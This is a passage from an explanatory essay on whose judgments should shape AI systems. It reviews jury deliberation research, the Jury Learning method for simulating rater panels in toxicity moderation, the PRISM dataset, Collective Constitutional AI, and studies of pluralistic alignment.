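Weighting the groups equally gives each worker about 2.3 times the influence of each customer, so it is less neutral than it looks. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer splits the workers into cashiers and cleaners and gives all three groups equal weight, the mean rises from 20 minutes to about 23, although nobody has changed their answer.

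### Polling and deliberation

Groups that talk to each other might settle some of these differences themselves. Lee's case for jurors voting as individuals depends partly on jurors talking to each other, because people with different experiences can correct each other only if they exchange views. Raters who work alone cannot correct each other in this way.

Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005), in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, studied jury deliberations in 50 civil cases in Pima County, which the Arizona Supreme Court let them film. Each jury had eight members, six of whom had to agree on a verdict. Thirty-three juries were unanimous on every claim, 16 reached a verdict with at least one member dissenting, and one could not reach a verdict.

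The jurors tested each other's conclusions and corrected mistakes about the evidence, which a poll does not allow. But discussion could also spread a bad reason. On one jury, seven members favored a modest award and kept pressing the eighth, who wanted more, even though they didn't need her vote. She gave in, to applause, after another juror pointed out that insurance had already paid the medical bills, a fact the law barred them from considering. A poll would have recorded her disagreement, and her original reasons might have been better than the one that changed her mind.

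Some juries were less patient because they knew that six votes were enough. On 37 of the 50 juries, someone mentioned the rule before the verdict. One foreperson told a dissenting juror, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you." On another jury, the members disagreed about what an instruction about a dangerous property meant. The dissenting juror had understood it correctly, but they stopped discussing it once the majority had enough votes.

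The outvoted jurors did not differ significantly from the majority in sex, race, age or education, and the researchers found none of their positions indefensible. The judges had written down how they would have decided each case. In the 14 split cases that allowed a comparison, the judge agreed with the majority in eight and with the outvoted jurors in six. When the jury was unanimous, the judge agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. The judges may have been wrong too, but these figures are a reason not to dismiss a minority's ratings as noise.

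Jurors also rated their deliberations from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Outvoted jurors | Majority jurors | Jurors on unanimous juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own influence | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Open-mindedness of the others | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| How thoroughly the jury considered everyone's views | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Outvoted jurors may have given low scores because they lost, but the winners on split juries also gave lower scores than members of unanimous juries. The groups also did not differ in how close they thought their cases were. However, every jury in the study worked under the same decision rule, so the comparison does not show what requiring unanimity would have changed. A mock-jury experiment that Diamond and colleagues cite is better evidence because it assigned decision rules at random. Jurors who needed only eight or ten votes out of twelve rated their deliberations as less thorough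 and each other as less open-minded.

Discussion usually does not change the verdict that most jurors favor at the start. In an older study of criminal juries, the side with fewer votes on the first ballot won about one case in ten. That figure may understate the effect of discussion, since juries often talk before they first vote. In an experiment with four possible verdicts, 13 of 69 mock juries did not end with the verdict that the majority had first preferred, and four of those 13 reached no verdict. For damages, the best predictor of the award is the median amount that jurors favor before discussion. A poll would therefore predict most juries' decisions fairly well.

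Deliberation is more useful to a developer who wants a coherent standard, because it shows which judgments people give up and why. The developer could have each rater judge the case alone, let small groups discuss it, and then collect verdicts again, this time with reasons. Judgments that survived discussion in many separate groups would deserve more weight than judgments that people dropped once they remembered the evidence correctly. Each group would have to include people with different views, because like-minded people often become more extreme when they talk only to each other.

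Discussion also makes unanimity more practical than it looked in Miller's theorem. Federal civil juries, usually of six people, had to be unanimous, yet only 0.8 percent failed to reach a verdict between 1980 and 1997. Jurors can persuade each other. Also, unlike a lone rater under Miller's rule, a single dissenter on a federal jury can block a verdict but cannot win one for the shop.

### Composing a jury of simulated raters

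Developers usually can't convene a jury for every question. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) offers a substitute, a model that predicts how individual raters would judge a new case and lets the user decide which raters to count. The researchers built it to detect toxic comments on social media, using 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When they reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", two people rating the same comment disagreed 36 percent of the time.

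The system learns from the text of each comment, the groups each rater belongs to, and the rater's own past ratings. The user then describes a jury, for example six women and six men. The system picks raters who fit the description, predicts each one's score and averages the scores. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same kind and reports the median of their averages and how many of the juries would have decided differently.

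A standard model, which gives everyone the same prediction, had an average error of 0.90 points in predicting individual ratings. Adding the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual histories as well reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from the individual histories, which fits Kahan and colleagues' finding that social traits explain little of how people judged the police chase. The standard model's error was also larger for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while jury learning's errors for the two groups were nearly equal (0.65 and 0.62).

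Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyze the choices of 16. Their juries included nearly three times as many non-white jurors as the original data had. On average, these juries changed 14 percent of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that divided raters more than usual. Jury learning as a whole can therefore change results, but the study doesn't show how much the moderators' choices contributed, because the comparison changed the model as well as the jury. Running jury learning with a jury that matched the original raters would separate the two effects.

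In the milk aisle example, suppose a jury has eight customers, who each set the limit at 10 minutes, and four workers, who each set it at 30. Their average is 16.7 minutes, so a shop that checks every 18 minutes fails. If a worker replaces one of the customers, the average rises to 18.3 and the shop passes. Jury learning can search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a decision. A shopkeeper who learned that his case had depended on one seat would have good reason to ask who had filled it and why.

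The user's power to choose the jurors is also the method's main danger. A user could leave out a group that would object or, as Gordon and colleagues warn, choose racist jurors and get a racist model. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it, much as American lawyers can object when the other side removes jurors on forbidden grounds. They also acknowledge that a platform might use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

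The method cannot reproduce deliberation, because the simulated jurors do not interact. It also has little data on small groups. Only 54 of the 11,262 raters in the test data were conservative Hispanic men, so a user who wanted several of them would keep getting the same few people.

### Whether broader pools change models

A system can learn only from the judgments of the people in its data. To include more people, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries and had them talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants rated up to four answers to each opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links every rating to a profile of the rater, so a researcher can leave out a group or change its weight and see how the results differ.

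PRISM includes samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, sex and ethnicity, but its participants as a whole do not represent the world's population. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and that all of them spoke English. The participants also disagreed about how important it was for a model to reflect their values. Their ratings averaged 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 26, while the average ratings for qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness ranged from 86 to 89.

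Participants chose their own topics, and some groups raised certain topics more often than other groups did. So the choice of raters can affect which cases a model learns from as well as the verdicts. For example, people who never shop in person would probably ask few questions about wet floors.

In Collective Constitutional AI, a project announced in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public for principles instead of ratings. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the widely supported rules into a constitution, which overlapped by about half with one Anthropic had written, and trained a model to follow it. This model did as well on tests of language and mathematics as a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, and it showed less social bias.

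The researchers looked for proposals with support across camps, scoring each by multiplying together the share of each camp that agreed. If 90 percent of one camp and 80 percent of the other support a rule, it scores 0.72. If everyone in a camp of 900 supports a rule but only 20 percent of a camp of 100 do, it has 92 percent support overall but scores only 0.2. The score protects small camps from being outvoted, but it favors rules that hardly anyone disputes. "Take reasonable care" would probably score high, while a rule about how often to check the milk aisle might score low.

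Two later studies give better evidence on whether it matters who does the rating. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. Training on the raters' conflicting judgments reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than training on the majority's judgment. A company that recruited a broader pool of raters could therefore lose much of the benefit by taking a majority vote.

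*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. Raters cannot express a preference for an answer they never see, so the researchers deliberately generated sets of answers that differed from each other. If every answer in a set recommends checking the milk aisle every 15 minutes, even a perfectly representative pool of raters cannot teach a model that people would prefer every 10 or 30 minutes.
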